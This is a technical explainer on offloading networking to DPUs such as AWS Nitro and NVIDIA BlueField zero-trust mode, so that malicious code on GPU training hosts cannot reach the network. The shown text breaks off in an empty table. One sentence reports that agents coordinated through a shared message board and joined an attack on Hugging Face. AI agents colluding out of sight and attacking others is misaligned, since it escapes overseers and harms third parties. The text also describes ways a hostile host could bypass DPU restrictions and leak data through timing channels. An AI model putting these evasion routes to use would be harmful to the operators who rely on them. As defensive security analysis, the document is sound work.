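# Offloading networking to a DPU to isolate untrusted host code in GPU training clusters

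## Why a training server's own software may not be trusted, and how it reaches the network

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It sits between a server and the network cable. Cloud companies use DPUs to take tasks such as packet encryption off their servers' main processors, but DPUs can also improve security. If the software that handles network traffic runs on the DPU, and the buffers that hold the traffic are in the DPU's memory, then code on the server has no direct route to the network. It must send its data through the DPU, which can block it.

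Companies and research groups have applied this idea to clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. The untrusted part is the *host*, which means the server's main processors, its memory and all the software running on them, but not the DPU plugged into the server. The reasons for distrusting the host vary between designs. A cloud provider worries about its customers, while a customer may worry about the cloud provider or about programs the customer installed itself.

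### A malicious library in the training job

Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a language model (continue training an existing one) on its confidential records. According to *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, requires 3.25 terabytes of GPU memory, or more than 40 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The bank doesn't own that many, so it rents six servers with eight GPUs each. It rents them as bare metal, which means whole physical machines without a hypervisor, the software layer that divides one machine into several virtual ones. The bank installs Linux, NVIDIA's drivers, the training library PyTorch, and many other packages for loading data, splitting the model across machines and logging progress.

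One of those packages is malicious. It runs inside the training job, so it can read whatever the job reads, including the bank's unencrypted records. It only needs a way to send them out of the building, and the training server's very fast network connection provides one.

Attackers have already put malicious code into training libraries. On 30 April 2026 Lightning AI announced that someone had tampered with PyTorch Lightning, its popular add-on to PyTorch. The company's advisory appears in OSV, a public vulnerability database, under the title *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). It lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 and advises anyone who installed them to replace every password and key. According to Paganini's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (2026), as soon as a program imported version 2.6.3, hidden code started a background process,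 downloaded a JavaScript runtime and ran an 11.4-megabyte scrambled program that searched for credentials. It also let the attackers run commands of their choosing. Microsoft saw the malware on only a small number of devices. The attackers were after cloud keys rather than training data, but anyone who can run any command inside a training job can also copy the training set.

Half a year later, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malicious code used Python startup hooks, which run whenever Python starts, and that it stole credentials and loaded more code from elsewhere. The untrusted code can now also be an AI agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly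 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bank could try to audit everything it installs. Lee and colleagues argue convincingly that this is hopeless, because the stack mixes open and closed code from many suppliers and changes quickly. The alternative is to let the code run but control what leaves the machine, which requires understanding how data gets out.

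### Queues, registers and the IOMMU

In an ordinary server, the network interface card (NIC) plugs into PCI Express (PCIe), the internal bus that connects the processors to devices such as GPUs and drives. A driver, the software that operates the card, exchanges information with it in two ways. *User Space Network Drivers* (Emmerich, Huber and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates both with a packet forwarder that takes under 1,000 lines of code, including the driver.

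One way is memory-mapped input/output (MMIO). The card's control registers appear as addresses in the host's memory map, so writing a number to one of these addresses changes a setting on the card. The other is direct memory access (DMA), in which the card reads and writes the host's main memory without the processor copying anything.

Sending a packet uses both MMIO and DMA. The driver sets aside host memory for a ring, a circular list of descriptors that each hold the physical address of a packet buffer. The program puts its packet into a buffer. The driver writes the buffer's address into the next free descriptor, then advances the ring's tail pointer with an MMIO write to the card. The card fetches the descriptor and then the packet by DMA, transmits the packet and marks the descriptor as done. To receive packets, the driver fills a ring with the addresses of empty buffers, and the card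 writes arriving packets into those buffers by DMA.

The rings and buffers are in host memory, and whoever controls the host's operating system also controls the network card's registers. That person can send any packet to any destination. They can also choose when each packet leaves, which matters nearly as much.

DMA is also dangerous because the card will read or write any physical address the driver gives it. A program that operates the card can therefore use it to reach memory that the operating system would otherwise block. Emmerich and colleagues point out that such a program in effect has full administrator rights, even after formally giving them up. They also lost a file system to stray DMA writes on a misconfigured server.

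The standard remedy is an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of the processor that translates and checks every address a device uses. The operating system gives each device a table of the memory pages it may touch, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. Each access then needs an extra lookup. Intel's IOMMU caches recent lookups, but in earlier measurements the cache held only 64 entries. With ordinary 4-kilobyte pages, 64 entries cover 256 kilobytes, while a ring of 512 buffers of 2 kilobytes each takes up 1 megabyte. Lookups therefore keep missing the cache, and Emmerich and colleagues measured a 62% drop in forwarding performance with small packets. With 2-megabyte pages, the drop disappeared.

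A well-configured IOMMU therefore adds little overhead and protects host memory from devices, but it does not protect the network from the host. A hypervisor can use the IOMMU to safely assign a card to a virtual machine, because the hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's tables and the virtual machine cannot change them. On the bank's bare-metal servers, the operating system fills in the tables, and it is part of the software the bank has reason to distrust.

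### Why GPU clusters bypass the processor

A training job on many servers spends much of its time combining results, through patterned exchanges called collective communication. The best known is AllReduce. If four GPUs hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, then after an AllReduce with addition each of them holds 10. In training, the numbers are gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that each GPU computes from its own share of the data, and there are billions of them. ReduceScatter also adds the numbers but leaves each GPU with only one slice of the total. AllGather gives every GPU the slices from all GPUs, so ReduceScatter followed by AllGather produces the same result as AllReduce. Broadcast copies data from one GPU to all the others. Lee and colleagues saw only these four operations, from NVIDIA's NCCL library, in their own fine-tuning, text-generation and molecular-simulation jobs.

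In the common ring method, *N* GPUs pass slices of data around a circle. Each GPU sends (*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the data during the ReduceScatter half and the same amount during the AllGather half. An 8-billion-parameter model with two-byte gradients has 16 gigabytes of gradients, so with many GPUs, one per server, each GPU sends close to 32 gigabytes per training step. This takes about 0.64 seconds on a link of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. Training software overlaps part of this transmission with computation, but expensive GPUs sit idle during the rest.

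Meta's engineers found collective communication two times slower on AMD's GPUs than with NCCL on NVIDIA's. They narrowed the gap to 10–15%, which made production-scale training of recommendation models possible, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, a message to another data-centre building takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack.

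Hence the clusters avoid every step that they can avoid. Between servers NCCL typically uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's NIC reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. A NIC that supports this is an RNIC. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives the reason for the choice: RDMA bypasses the operating system's kernel and so keeps delays low. *JingZhao* (2024), which presents a framework for prototyping NICs, sets out how a send proceeds:

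1. The program registers a buffer, so that the NIC may use it.
2. It writes a work request, which contains the buffer's address, into a send queue.
3. It "rings the doorbell", a single MMIO write that alerts the NIC.
4. The NIC fetches the request by DMA, then the data by DMA, adds packet headers and transmits.
5. The NIC writes a completion notice into another queue in host memory.

*Breaking Band* (2020) counts one MMIO write, two DMA reads and one DMA write on the bus for one message. The kernel takes part only in memory registration. In a one-sided RDMA write, the receiving NIC writes the data directly to memory addresses that the two sides agreed on beforehand, without involving the receiving processor.

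GPUDirect RDMA also lets the NIC read and write GPU memory directly, through a window that the GPU exposes on the PCIe bus. Without this feature, data must move from the GPU into host memory before the NIC can fetch it. Preparing a region of GPU memory for direct access can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA's manual for the feature, *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), recommends leaving regions ready for reuse after a transfer ends, which means the NIC keeps its access to them.

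According to the manual, GPUDirect RDMA works only if all devices see the same physical addresses, so administrators must either disable the IOMMU or set it to pass addresses through unchanged. A server set up this way for fast training therefore lacks the address translation that usually protects against stray DMA.

By default, NCCL also copies data within GPU memory. The sender copies it into a staging buffer, and the receiver copies it out of another one. Si and colleagues found that this copying could double the time for a transfer between two servers. Their replacement, NCCLX, moves data directly from the source buffer to the destination buffer. This change and several others shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12%.

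A guard against the malicious library cannot sit in the host's kernel, because RDMA traffic bypasses it. *FlatProxy* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with the software that supervises traffic between cloud services. That software relies on packet-filter rules in the kernel, so it cannot monitor an accelerator that talks to the network directly. *FlatProxy* moves the supervisor to the point where the network cable enters the machine. But a guard there that holds each message in its own memory to inspect or encrypt it would reintroduce the kind of staging copy that Meta's engineers worked to remove.

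### Inside a DPU, and two ways to wire it

Lee and colleagues built their system on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a DPU they describe as an RNIC with encryption hardware, a general-purpose Arm processor, a PCIe switch, main memory and flash storage on one card. Amazon's Nitro card, Microsoft's Azure Boost, Intel's IPU and AMD's Pensando are similar devices. Li and colleagues divide the typical DPU by function, which is more useful for security. Their division includes memory, connections to the host and the network, a control plane that configures the device and manages its resources, and a separate data plane that moves and processes traffic.

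The PCIe switch on the card determines what the host can see. In a *direct* wiring, the DPU exposes its RNIC to the host. The host writes to the RNIC's registers and the RNIC reads host or GPU memory, as with an ordinary card. The DPU's Arm processor can still set traffic rules in a small switch built into the card, but it does not handle each message. In a *mediated* wiring, the host cannot see the RNIC. It sends commands and data to the DPU's processor, which checks or transforms them and then operates the RNIC for the host.

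Direct wiring is fast but leaves the host in control of the queues. Mediated wiring removes that control, but it sends traffic from a very fast link through modest processor cores. On the older BlueField-2, Li and colleagues found that functions that fit into the built-in switch ran faster than on the host, while functions that needed the Arm cores ran slower. BlueField-3 has 16 such cores for up to 400 gigabits per second. If they had to copy every byte, each core would handle about 3 gigabytes per second, before any encryption or checking. A mediated design for training traffic therefore has to give the cores lighter work than copying.

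Either wiring helps only if the host cannot change it. If a DPU accepts configuration commands from the host, any malicious program with administrator rights on the host can make the DPU expose its RNIC.

### Four meanings of "untrusted host"

A *trusted computing base* is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. If the claim is that the bank's records stay secret, the trusted computing base on an ordinary server includes PyTorch Lightning, because a bad version of it could leak the records. Each design for an untrusted host removes something from the trusted computing base, and what it removes depends on who distrusts whom.

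| Who distrusts whom | What "untrusted host" covers | What must still behave |
|---|---|---|
| The operator distrusts the tenant | Everything the tenant runs, including the operating system | The operator's DPU and its software |
| The data owner distrusts the operator's software | Hypervisor and management tools, but not the owner's own programs | The processor and GPU hardware, and the owner's own programs |
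| The data owner distrusts its own training software | Everything on the server, including what the owner installed | The DPU and the code the owner put on it |
| An outside inspector distrusts the data centre's owner | The servers, the cabling and the staff, and possibly the DPU | Some device that the inspector can verify |

A cloud operator that rents out bare-metal servers gives a stranger full control of a machine, then rents the same machine to someone else. The first tenant might rewrite the network card's firmware to spy on the next, or send packets using a neighbour's address. A DPU under the operator's control can prevent both. It does little for the bank, where the problem is a program authorized to run on the server.

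The bank may also fear a rogue administrator at the cloud operator, or a hacker who has broken into the cloud's management systems. The usual defence is a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the hypervisor and the cloud operator. An administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext. Recent GPUs extend the encryption to their own work. But this protection does not stop the malicious library, because the library runs inside the virtual machine, where the data is readable.

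To contain the library, the bank needs a guard outside the host and under the bank's own control. A mediated DPU can serve if the bank can verify remotely what runs on it. The bank can do this through *attestation*, in which hardware signs a report that lets a remote party check which firmware and software are running. The bank would send its encryption keys to a DPU only after a signed report showed that the DPU was running the exact guard program the bank had approved. But the bank wants to load its own code onto the DPU, which the operator wants to keep closed to tenants. Lee and colleagues, who distrust both the training software and the cloud's software, require a DPU that serves a single tenant.

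A guard that encrypts everything and permits only approved destinations still leaves a *covert channel*, a way to leak information by varying something observable that was not meant to carry data. The library could delay the job's legitimate packets so that a one-millisecond gap means 0 and a two-millisecond gap means 1. Someone watching a network switch could then read a 256-bit key from 256 gaps in about half a second. Encryption hides the packets' contents but not their timing or length. The library can also cause delays without touching the network, by flooding host memory with requests that slow the NIC's reads, which is a strong reason to keep the network buffers on the DPU.

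A DPU gives weaker assurance to an outside inspector, such as one checking that a data centre keeps to an agreement on AI training, because the suspect owns the building and can plug a second network card into a server to route traffic around the DPU. Lee and colleagues count a second card as a physical attack and leave it out of scope, reasoning that a large cloud company would ruin itself by cheating its customers. The bank can reasonably accept that assumption, but the inspector cannot, because the inspection is meant to find out whether the owner is cheating.

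## AWS Nitro: a cloud provider keeps control of the network card

Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the first cloud operator to use DPUs on a large scale to protect itself from its tenants. Its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) rents out whole servers and virtual machines, each called an instance. AWS introduced its design, the Nitro System, in 2017 with the C5 instance family (AWSInsider, 2024). The whitepaper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes Nitro as the platform for all EC2 instances launched since the beginning of 2018.

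AWS also uses Nitro to sell GPU capacity. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, named Nitro's security and AWS's own fast network as reasons to run NVIDIA GPUs on AWS (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). AWS plans to add two million of those GPUs over two years.

### The cards, the chip and the order of starting up

A Nitro server has a main board, which carries the processors that run customers' programs, and one or more Nitro Cards. Each card is a DPU that runs its own AWS firmware and connects to the main board over PCIe. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, these cards handle everything that connects the server to the outside world, including the customer's network and disks. The cards communicate over a private network inside the server's case, independent of the main board. AWS also rents out Mac minis by putting each one in a case with a Nitro card and connecting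 the two with a Thunderbolt cable.

The main card, the Nitro Controller, holds the root of trust, meaning the part on which every later check depends. It stores the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted drive attached directly to the card. A second component, the Nitro Security Chip, sits on the main board and takes orders from the Controller. It controls the reset pins of the main processors and of the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small separate computer that powers, resets and updates a server. The server therefore starts in a fixed order:

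1. The Controller starts from code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. This code measures and verifies the next stage of firmware.
2. If nothing has changed, the Controller can use keys locked in a trusted platform module, a tamper-resistant key store, to decrypt what it needs to continue. If something has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
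3. The Security Chip meanwhile holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so neither can run any code.
4. The Controller verifies the BIOS (the first program the main processors run), the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware.
5. The Controller tells the Security Chip to release the main processors and the BMC.

If AWS divides the server into virtual machines, the Controller also supplies the Nitro Hypervisor, which it presents to the main board as a read-only boot drive. The hypervisor has no network stack, no general-purpose file system, no drivers for peripheral devices and no shell for an administrator to log in to. It mainly divides memory and processor cores among the virtual machines and assigns devices to them. The cards split each of their devices into several virtual ones, so the hypervisor can give each virtual machine its own, and data doesn't have to pass through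 the hypervisor.

### Commands travel in one direction

AWS's control plane, the set of services that create and delete instances, sends commands to the Controller over a dedicated network. The Controller authenticates each command, carries it out and returns the result. On servers with a hypervisor, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller in the same way. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor never initiates communication with the Controller, and the Controller never initiates communication with the control plane. The Controller sends usage statistics and logs only when the control plane requests them.

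This rule makes intrusions easier to notice. An attacker who took over the hypervisor might try to contact the cards, and one who took over the Controller might try to contact the control plane. Either attempt would be abnormal, and AWS has designed EC2 to block it and alert its staff. AWS has also proved mathematically that the Controller's code for reading control messages has no memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, whatever arrives from the network.

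### A bare-metal tenant with full root

A bare-metal instance is the hardest case for this design, because the tenant has root (full administrator rights) on the main processors. It also has no hypervisor, which usually protects a server's firmware, so the tenant could normally rewrite the BIOS.

The Security Chip prevents this. While the server runs, the chip intercepts every operation on the main board's permanent storage and on the slow management buses that software usually uses to update firmware. It also sits on the PCIe link between the main processors and the BMC, where AWS can block traffic. The next time the server resets, the Controller checks the firmware again before the processors start.

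| Part of the server | What a tenant with root can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors and memory | Run any operating system and read or change all of the memory | The reset pins |
| Main-board firmware | Boot from it | Rewriting it |
| Network | Send and receive through the devices that the card presents | The card's firmware and encryption keys, and AWS's control network |
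| Disks | Read and write its own data | The disk encryption keys and the Controller's own drive |
| BMC | Nothing, with the Security Chip's firewall on | Its firmware and its private link to the Controller |

The tenant cannot stop AWS from taking back the machine either. The Controller can start, stop and reset a bare-metal server through its private connection to the BMC and through the Security Chip, without the cooperation of the tenant's operating system. In IOValve, Lee and colleagues also use a DPU's control over the BMC, and NVIDIA's zero-trust mode for BlueField places similar restrictions on a host.

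The encryption keys for the network and the disks exist in plaintext only in the cards' memory. Recent cards use them to encrypt all traffic between instances on suitably equipped servers. AWS says this does not slow the network, though the whitepaper's chapter on the hardware gives no measurements. The tenant's programs never handle these keys, but they work with the data before the card encrypts it.

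A bare-metal tenant who wants to break out has to attack the cards through the devices they present over PCIe, which include a network adapter, disks and a serial port. AWS's proof about control messages covers the side of the Controller that faces AWS's own network, and AWS describes no such proof for the tenant's side. Bare metal also lacks the alarm on the hypervisor. The boundary therefore depends on the cards' firmware safely handling any request a hostile tenant can construct. The firmware is much less code than a conventional hypervisor with its drivers, but outsiders largely have to trust AWS about its quality.

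### Fast networking through a restricted device

Training jobs bypass the operating system's kernel to save time, so AWS had to give tenants a fast path to the network without giving them control of the network card. It does this with the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a device implemented by the Nitro card that customers can attach to an instance. *A Cloud-Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC* (Shalev, Ayoub et al., 2020) explains how EFA works on both virtual and bare-metal servers.

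To the tenant's software, EFA looks much like an RNIC, and NCCL supports it. The Nitro card runs the transport protocol, which paces packets, chooses their routes and resends lost ones. An ordinary RNIC also does this work in hardware, but the host's administrator can change its settings and firmware, whereas AWS controls those on the Nitro card.

AWS wrote its own protocol, scalable reliable datagram (SRD), because it found the existing ones unsuitable. TCP, the standard protocol of the internet, usually keeps all packets of a connection on one path through the data centre. If two heavy connections land on the same path, packets get lost, and TCP can take from 50 milliseconds to several seconds to recover. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) needed each switch to pause its neighbours when its buffers filled up. In a network as large as AWS's, those pauses spread congestion and occasionally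 stopped traffic completely.

SRD instead spreads the packets of a single connection over many paths. The card measures the round-trip time on each path, avoids slow paths and reduces its sending rate when most paths slow down at once. Because packets take different paths, they can arrive out of order. Sorting them on the card would use scarce memory, so the card passes them to the host as they arrive, and software on the host restores the order where the application needs it.

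Shalev and colleagues tested SRD against TCP on the same servers. In one test, 48 processes on four servers sent data to a fifth server over its 100-gigabit-per-second link. If each process sends 2 megabytes, the link needs at least 7.7 milliseconds to carry everything. TCP waits at least 50 milliseconds before it resends a lost packet, so recovering from one loss can take more than six times that minimum. Across different transfer sizes, the slowest TCP transfer took 3 to 20 times the ideal time, while SRD stayed close to the ideal.

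In a second test, eight servers sent data to eight others over a network with enough capacity for all the traffic. TCP transfers took on average 50% longer than the ideal, and the slowest took 10 to 100 times as long as the ideal. The median SRD transfer took 15% longer than the ideal, and the slowest was faster than TCP's average. The slowest transfers matter most in training because every GPU waits for the last one to finish exchanging results.

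These tests show that a tenant can have a fast network without controlling the card. They don't show how much performance the tenant loses under that restriction, because Shalev and colleagues compared SRD only with TCP in its default configuration, not with RoCE on a card that the tenant controls. They also measured simple data transfers rather than GPU training.

EFA shares features with both the direct and mediated wirings. The tenant's program fills the device's queues itself, as in a direct wiring, and data moves between the instance and the card without passing through other software. But AWS's code on the card controls how packets travel, as it would in a mediated wiring. The tenant still chooses what to send, when, and to which permitted destination. SRD may smooth out some deliberate gaps between messages, but AWS designed its pacing to prevent congestion, and a program could probably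 still signal through timing on a quiet network.

### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven claims. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to a host, read content on encrypted disks, or read encrypted data on the network, and that no administrative command can reach customers' content. The other three are that every administrative command requires authorization, that AWS logs every such command, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan concluded that the design supports all seven claims, and they found no other way in for AWS staff.

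Redford and Kuan worked from interviews with senior Nitro engineers, screen-sharing sessions and documents, some of which they could read only on an AWS system. They ran no hands-on tests. The cards, their firmware and software, the hypervisor and physical security were out of scope. Redford and Kuan state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that AWS built the system as designed. They support the seventh claim partly by arguing that everyone with access has an incentive to keep unauthorized code out. This resembles the argument from reputation that Lee and colleagues make about cloud companies.

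The review is useful evidence that AWS did not build Nitro with a way for its staff to read customers' data. It provides very little evidence about whether a bare-metal tenant could attack the card, because all seven claims concern AWS's employees and administrative commands. AWS has since described the result too broadly. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an AWS vice president, states that NCC Group affirmed "all Nitro System security claims".

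### Additions in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent addition is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in late 2025 and released in June 2026. This small program takes over the hypervisor's most sensitive job, keeping virtual machines apart. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which machines to create and when to run them, but it must now go through the engine for any operation that touches a customer's memory. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that AWS has proved that the engine keeps each virtual machine's private data from being read or changed without authorization. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly.

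Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs. The proofs cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, but not yet the management of PCI devices, which include network cards and GPUs.

The engine currently changes little for a GPU training cluster. It separates virtual machines from one another, so it serves no purpose on a bare-metal server. AWS also released it on instances with its own Graviton5 processors. AWS's newest GPU instances, the P7, use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform instead and became generally available on 1 December 2026 (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*).

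In 2025 AWS also introduced attestation for EC2 instances. It would detect that an intruder had replaced the bank's software, but not that a package the bank had itself installed and approved was malicious.

### A malicious library on a Nitro server

If the bank moved its fine-tuning job to Nitro servers, the malicious library would still run inside the job and could still read the bank's records. It could then open a connection to the attackers' server and send the records through the network device that the bank is entitled to use. If the bank's rules allowed the connection, the Nitro card would deliver the data, since it is meant to carry traffic the tenant permits.

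The bank can make those rules stricter by editing its security group, the list of permitted connections that a customer writes in EC2. But AWS's *Get started with EFA and MPI for HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* says that EFA requires a security group that allows all traffic among its own members. The library can therefore move records freely between training servers, and it can send them out if just one server has a permitted connection to the outside, perhaps for downloading packages or saving copies of the model.

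AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes defences that keep one customer from spying on another, mainly by never letting two customers use a processor core at the same time. These defences don't stop a program from deliberately leaking its own customer's data, and AWS does not claim that they do.

Nitro Enclaves, an older feature, come closer to what the bank needs. An enclave is a separate virtual machine that even the instance's administrators cannot look into, and the bank could keep its most valuable keys there. But the hypervisor builds an enclave from only processor cores and memory, so the training job, which needs GPUs, would run outside it, along with the records and the library. To check what the job sends, the bank would need its own software on the network card, where AWS allows only its own signed software to run.

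## BlueField zero-trust mode: what the host can and cannot do to its DPU

NVIDIA sells BlueField DPUs to anyone, so owners can run their own software on the card, which AWS doesn't allow on Nitro. Owners must also decide how much control the host server has over the card, and the factory settings give the host a lot of control.

### NIC mode, DPU mode and zero-trust mode

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes. In NIC mode the card works as an ordinary network adapter, and on BlueField-3 the Arm cores are inactive, which saves power, improves network performance and uses less host memory. In DPU mode the Arm cores run their own operating system, and software on them controls the network hardware. Zero-trust mode, also called restricted mode, is DPU mode with extra limits on what the host may do to the card.

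NVIDIA labels both NIC mode and plain DPU mode "host-trusted". In plain DPU mode, an administrator on the host can by default switch the card to NIC mode with one command. After the next reset, the Arm cores no longer run, nor does any packet filter on them. If the bank's malicious library gained root on the host, it could disable such a filter this way. Plain DPU mode therefore does not defend against a hostile host, although it is the factory setting for cards sold as DPUs.

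Many GPU clusters start from an even weaker setting. NVIDIA also sells BlueField-3 as a "SuperNIC", a version meant for traffic between GPUs, and ships it in NIC mode. (BlueField Astra, a later design, puts such cards under the control of a separate DPU.)

### The route of a packet in DPU mode

Inside the card, a small hardware switch called the embedded switch connects the host, the Arm cores and the network port. The card shows the host a *network function*, a PCIe device that looks like a normal network card. On the Arm side, each such function has a counterpart called a representor, through which the Arm cores receive the host's packets. When the bank's server sends its first packet to another server, the following happens:

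1. The host's driver queues the packet as it would with any other card, and the card fetches it and passes it to the embedded switch.
2. The embedded switch has no rule for this flow yet, so it delivers the packet to the representor.
3. A virtual switch, which is a program on the Arm cores, reads the packet from the representor and either drops it or sends it out.
4. If it allows the flow, the virtual switch also writes a rule into the embedded switch. Later packets of the same flow match the rule and go straight to the wire.

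NVIDIA calls the route through the Arm cores the slow path and the direct route the fast path. A training job exchanges gigabytes between the same servers at every step, so nearly all of its traffic can take the fast path, and the Arm cores don't become a bottleneck. But the checks on the fast path are simpler. In a 2026 post on securing AI data centres, NVIDIA describes using the hardware as a firewall that tracks connections and filters by address and port. Such a firewall can stop the library from contacting an unknown server, but it cannot detect the bank's records inside a permitted flow.

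Only the DPU's Arm side can program the embedded switch. The DPU also stores its interface configuration in its own memory. When the server starts, the DPU blocks the host's traffic until the virtual switch has loaded its rules. The default rules let traffic through, so an operator who wants a filter has to write one.

Some GPU clusters use InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet, in which a program called the subnet manager assigns addresses and routes for the whole network. In DPU mode, the subnet manager must run on the Arm side, and the usual tools for mapping the network don't work from the host.

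### The five restricted operations

Zero-trust mode can take five abilities away from the host. NVIDIA lists them but doesn't describe the attacks they would allow, most of which are easy to work out.

The most dangerous kind of host access is access to the RShim, a management device that the card exposes on the PCIe bus next to its network function. According to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, the host can use it to install a new operating system on the card, reset the Arm cores, open the card's console and log in over a virtual network link. A malicious program with root on the host could replace the operator's virtual switch with one that lets all traffic through. It wouldn't need the card's password, because it could install a system with its own password.

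Firmware flashing is the next most serious risk. The network hardware's firmware sits below the Arm cores' operating system, so malicious firmware could survive reinstalling both the server and the DPU and spy on the next tenant. Even if the card accepts only NVIDIA-signed firmware, an attacker might be able to restore an older signed version with a known flaw.

The port owner controls the physical network port. A hostile host that made itself the owner could change the link's settings or shut the link down, and a shutdown would also cut off the DPU and any other server that shares the card.

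The hardware counter restriction in NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* stops the host from reading the physical port's counters, which cover all traffic through the port, including the DPU's own. A host that read them many times a second could learn when the DPU or another server was sending and how much. Two programs could also use the counters as a covert channel, with one varying its traffic and the other reading the totals.

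The tracer is a diagnostic tool that records what the card's firmware is doing. An attacker looking for a bug could send the firmware malformed requests and use the tracer to watch how it handles them.

Administrators can apply these restrictions individually, so a card in zero-trust mode may still have some of them turned off. NVIDIA's *BlueField External Host Priv Configuration* describes a separate menu on the Arm side that controls whether the host may access the card's flash memory and whether it may update the congestion-control algorithm, which determines how fast the card sends on a busy network.

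### Turning the restrictions on and checking them

To turn on zero-trust mode, the administrator logs in to the Arm side and runs `mlxprivhost` with the option `r`, for "restrict", and four flags that disable the RShim, the tracer, the counters and port ownership. The restriction itself covers firmware flashing, so the command has no flag for it. The administrator can also set the restriction through the card's own BMC. The host cannot turn zero-trust mode on or off.

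The basic restriction takes effect immediately, but the flags do not. According to the `mlxprivhost` manual, blocking the RShim requires a power cycle, while the other three flags require a firmware reset. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* requires a power cycle after setting any of the four. Until the power cycle, hostile code already running on the host can still use the RShim device to replace the card's operating system.

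To lift the restrictions, the administrator runs the same tool from the Arm side with the option `p`, for "privilege". NVIDIA does not support switching directly from zero-trust mode to NIC mode. The administrator must first return to DPU mode and reset the system, so the host can no longer switch to NIC mode with one command, as it can from plain DPU mode.

There are several ways to check the mode, and some of them can mislead:

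- On the host, the tool `mlxconfig` shows a setting called `INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE`. The value `ENABLED(0)` means DPU mode and `DISABLED(1)` means NIC mode. The letters `RO`, for "read only", in front of the setting indicate zero-trust mode.
- The host's startup menu and the mode field in the card's BMC distinguish only between DPU mode and NIC mode, so a card without any restrictions looks the same there as a fully restricted one.
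- On the Arm side, `mlxprivhost` with the options `q --full` lists the privilege level of each attached host and the state of each flag. This is the most complete answer.

If administrators cannot update the firmware from the host, the card may be in isolated mode. NVIDIA (2025) recommends checking for this and notes that BlueField operates in privileged mode by default.

If the host may be compromised, its output is weak evidence, because compromised software can display whatever the attacker wants. The bank would need to get the information from the DPU itself, preferably in a signed attestation report.

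The server's BMC is another way around the restrictions. It can switch a card from plain DPU mode to NIC mode, and NVIDIA provides no way to prevent this. If the card treats the BMC as trusted, the BMC can also turn the host's RShim access back on. AWS puts a firewall between a bare-metal tenant and the BMC, and a BlueField operator needs something equivalent. The card's own BMC also needs protection because it can lift the restrictions and comes with a default password. NVIDIA prints that password in a public guide and instructs administrators to change it before setting up the card. All the restrictions also depend on the card's firmware having no flaw that lets the host bypass them.

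### A restricted host still has a network card

By default, a host in zero-trust mode can reach the network without going through software on the DPU. The older edition of *Modes of Operation* says that in DPU mode "a network function is still exposed to the host", with limited privileges, and zero-trust mode does not remove that function.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a deployment of two bare-metal servers, each with a BlueField-3, and treats both hosts as untrusted. Each DPU acts as a router for its server, and administrators manage the DPUs over a separate network. Each DPU appears to its host as a standard network card, and the host cannot access the DPU's management functions. The guide also demonstrates fast RDMA and TCP traffic between the two servers.

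Zero-trust mode uses the direct wiring described earlier, with the controls on the Arm side. It prevents the malicious library from changing the rules for its traffic, but the library can still fill the card's queues, choose when each packet leaves, and have the card read and write host memory.

To hide the network card, the administrator also has to set `NUM_OF_PF` to 0. According to NVIDIA's *Controlling Host PF and VF Parameters*, this removes the physical network functions from the host, which then cannot create virtual ones either. The change requires a reboot of the BlueField, after which only the Arm side can restore the functions. NVIDIA offers the setting to customers who want the DPU to give the host only storage or other emulated devices.

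Hiding the network card from the host does not close the RShim, the card's management interface. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *For the BF3 sku 900-9D3B6-00CV-AA0, how to see the BF3 connectx7 ethernet*, a user could not find a BlueField-3's Ethernet controller. The server listed only the management interface because `NUM_OF_PF` was 0. A hostile host in the same position could have used that interface to install its own operating system on the card, then restored the network functions from the Arm side.

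An administrator therefore has two separate choices to make:

| | Host sees a network function | Host sees no network function |
|---|---|---|
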